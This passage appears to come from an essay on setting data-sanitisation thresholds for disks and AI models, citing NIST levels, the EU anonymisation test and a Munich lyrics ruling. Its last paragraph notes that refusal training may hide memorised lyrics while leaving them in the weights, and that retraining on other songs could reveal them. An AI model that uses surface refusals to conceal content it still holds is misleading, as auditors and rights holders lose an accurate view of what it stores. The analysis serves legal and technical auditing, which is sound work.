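If the price of computation halves every two years and nothing else changes, keeping data from someone with a budget of B for T years requires a recovery cost above B × 2^(T/2) today. For example, to keep records from anyone with $1 million for ten years, a hospital needs a recovery cost above $32 million now, plus a margin for better recovery methods.

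None of the official thresholds is this explicit. The NIST levels describe the reader's tools but set no minimum cost for recovery, and the EU test lists cost and time but sets no limit for either. Experience can fill these gaps for disks, because engineers have been recovering data from them for decades, but models have a much shorter record. A standard for models could follow the NIST structure, with a lower level that withstands ordinary prompts and a higher one that withstands retraining and inspection of the weights. But the state-of-the-art attack on a model can change within months, so a certificate would need a date and a list of the attacks the testers had tried.

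The NIST draft tells organisations to consider how long data will stay sensitive, and to review the sensitivity of each system's data at least every three years. The EU test takes account of developing technology, so a dataset that is anonymous today could become personal data later. A later review is too late once the owner has sold a drive or people have downloaded a model's weights, so in these cases the threshold has to cover the whole time the data will stay sensitive from the start.

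A threshold also encourages people to defend only against the readers it specifies. After the Munich ruling, a developer could train a model to refuse requests for lyrics, so that users' simple prompts no longer produced infringing text. But the court treated storing the lyrics as a separate infringement from repeating them, and refusal training might leave the stored lyrics almost unchanged. To prove that the model still contained them, a claimant would then need a stronger method, such as retraining the model on other songs, which requires access to the weights.
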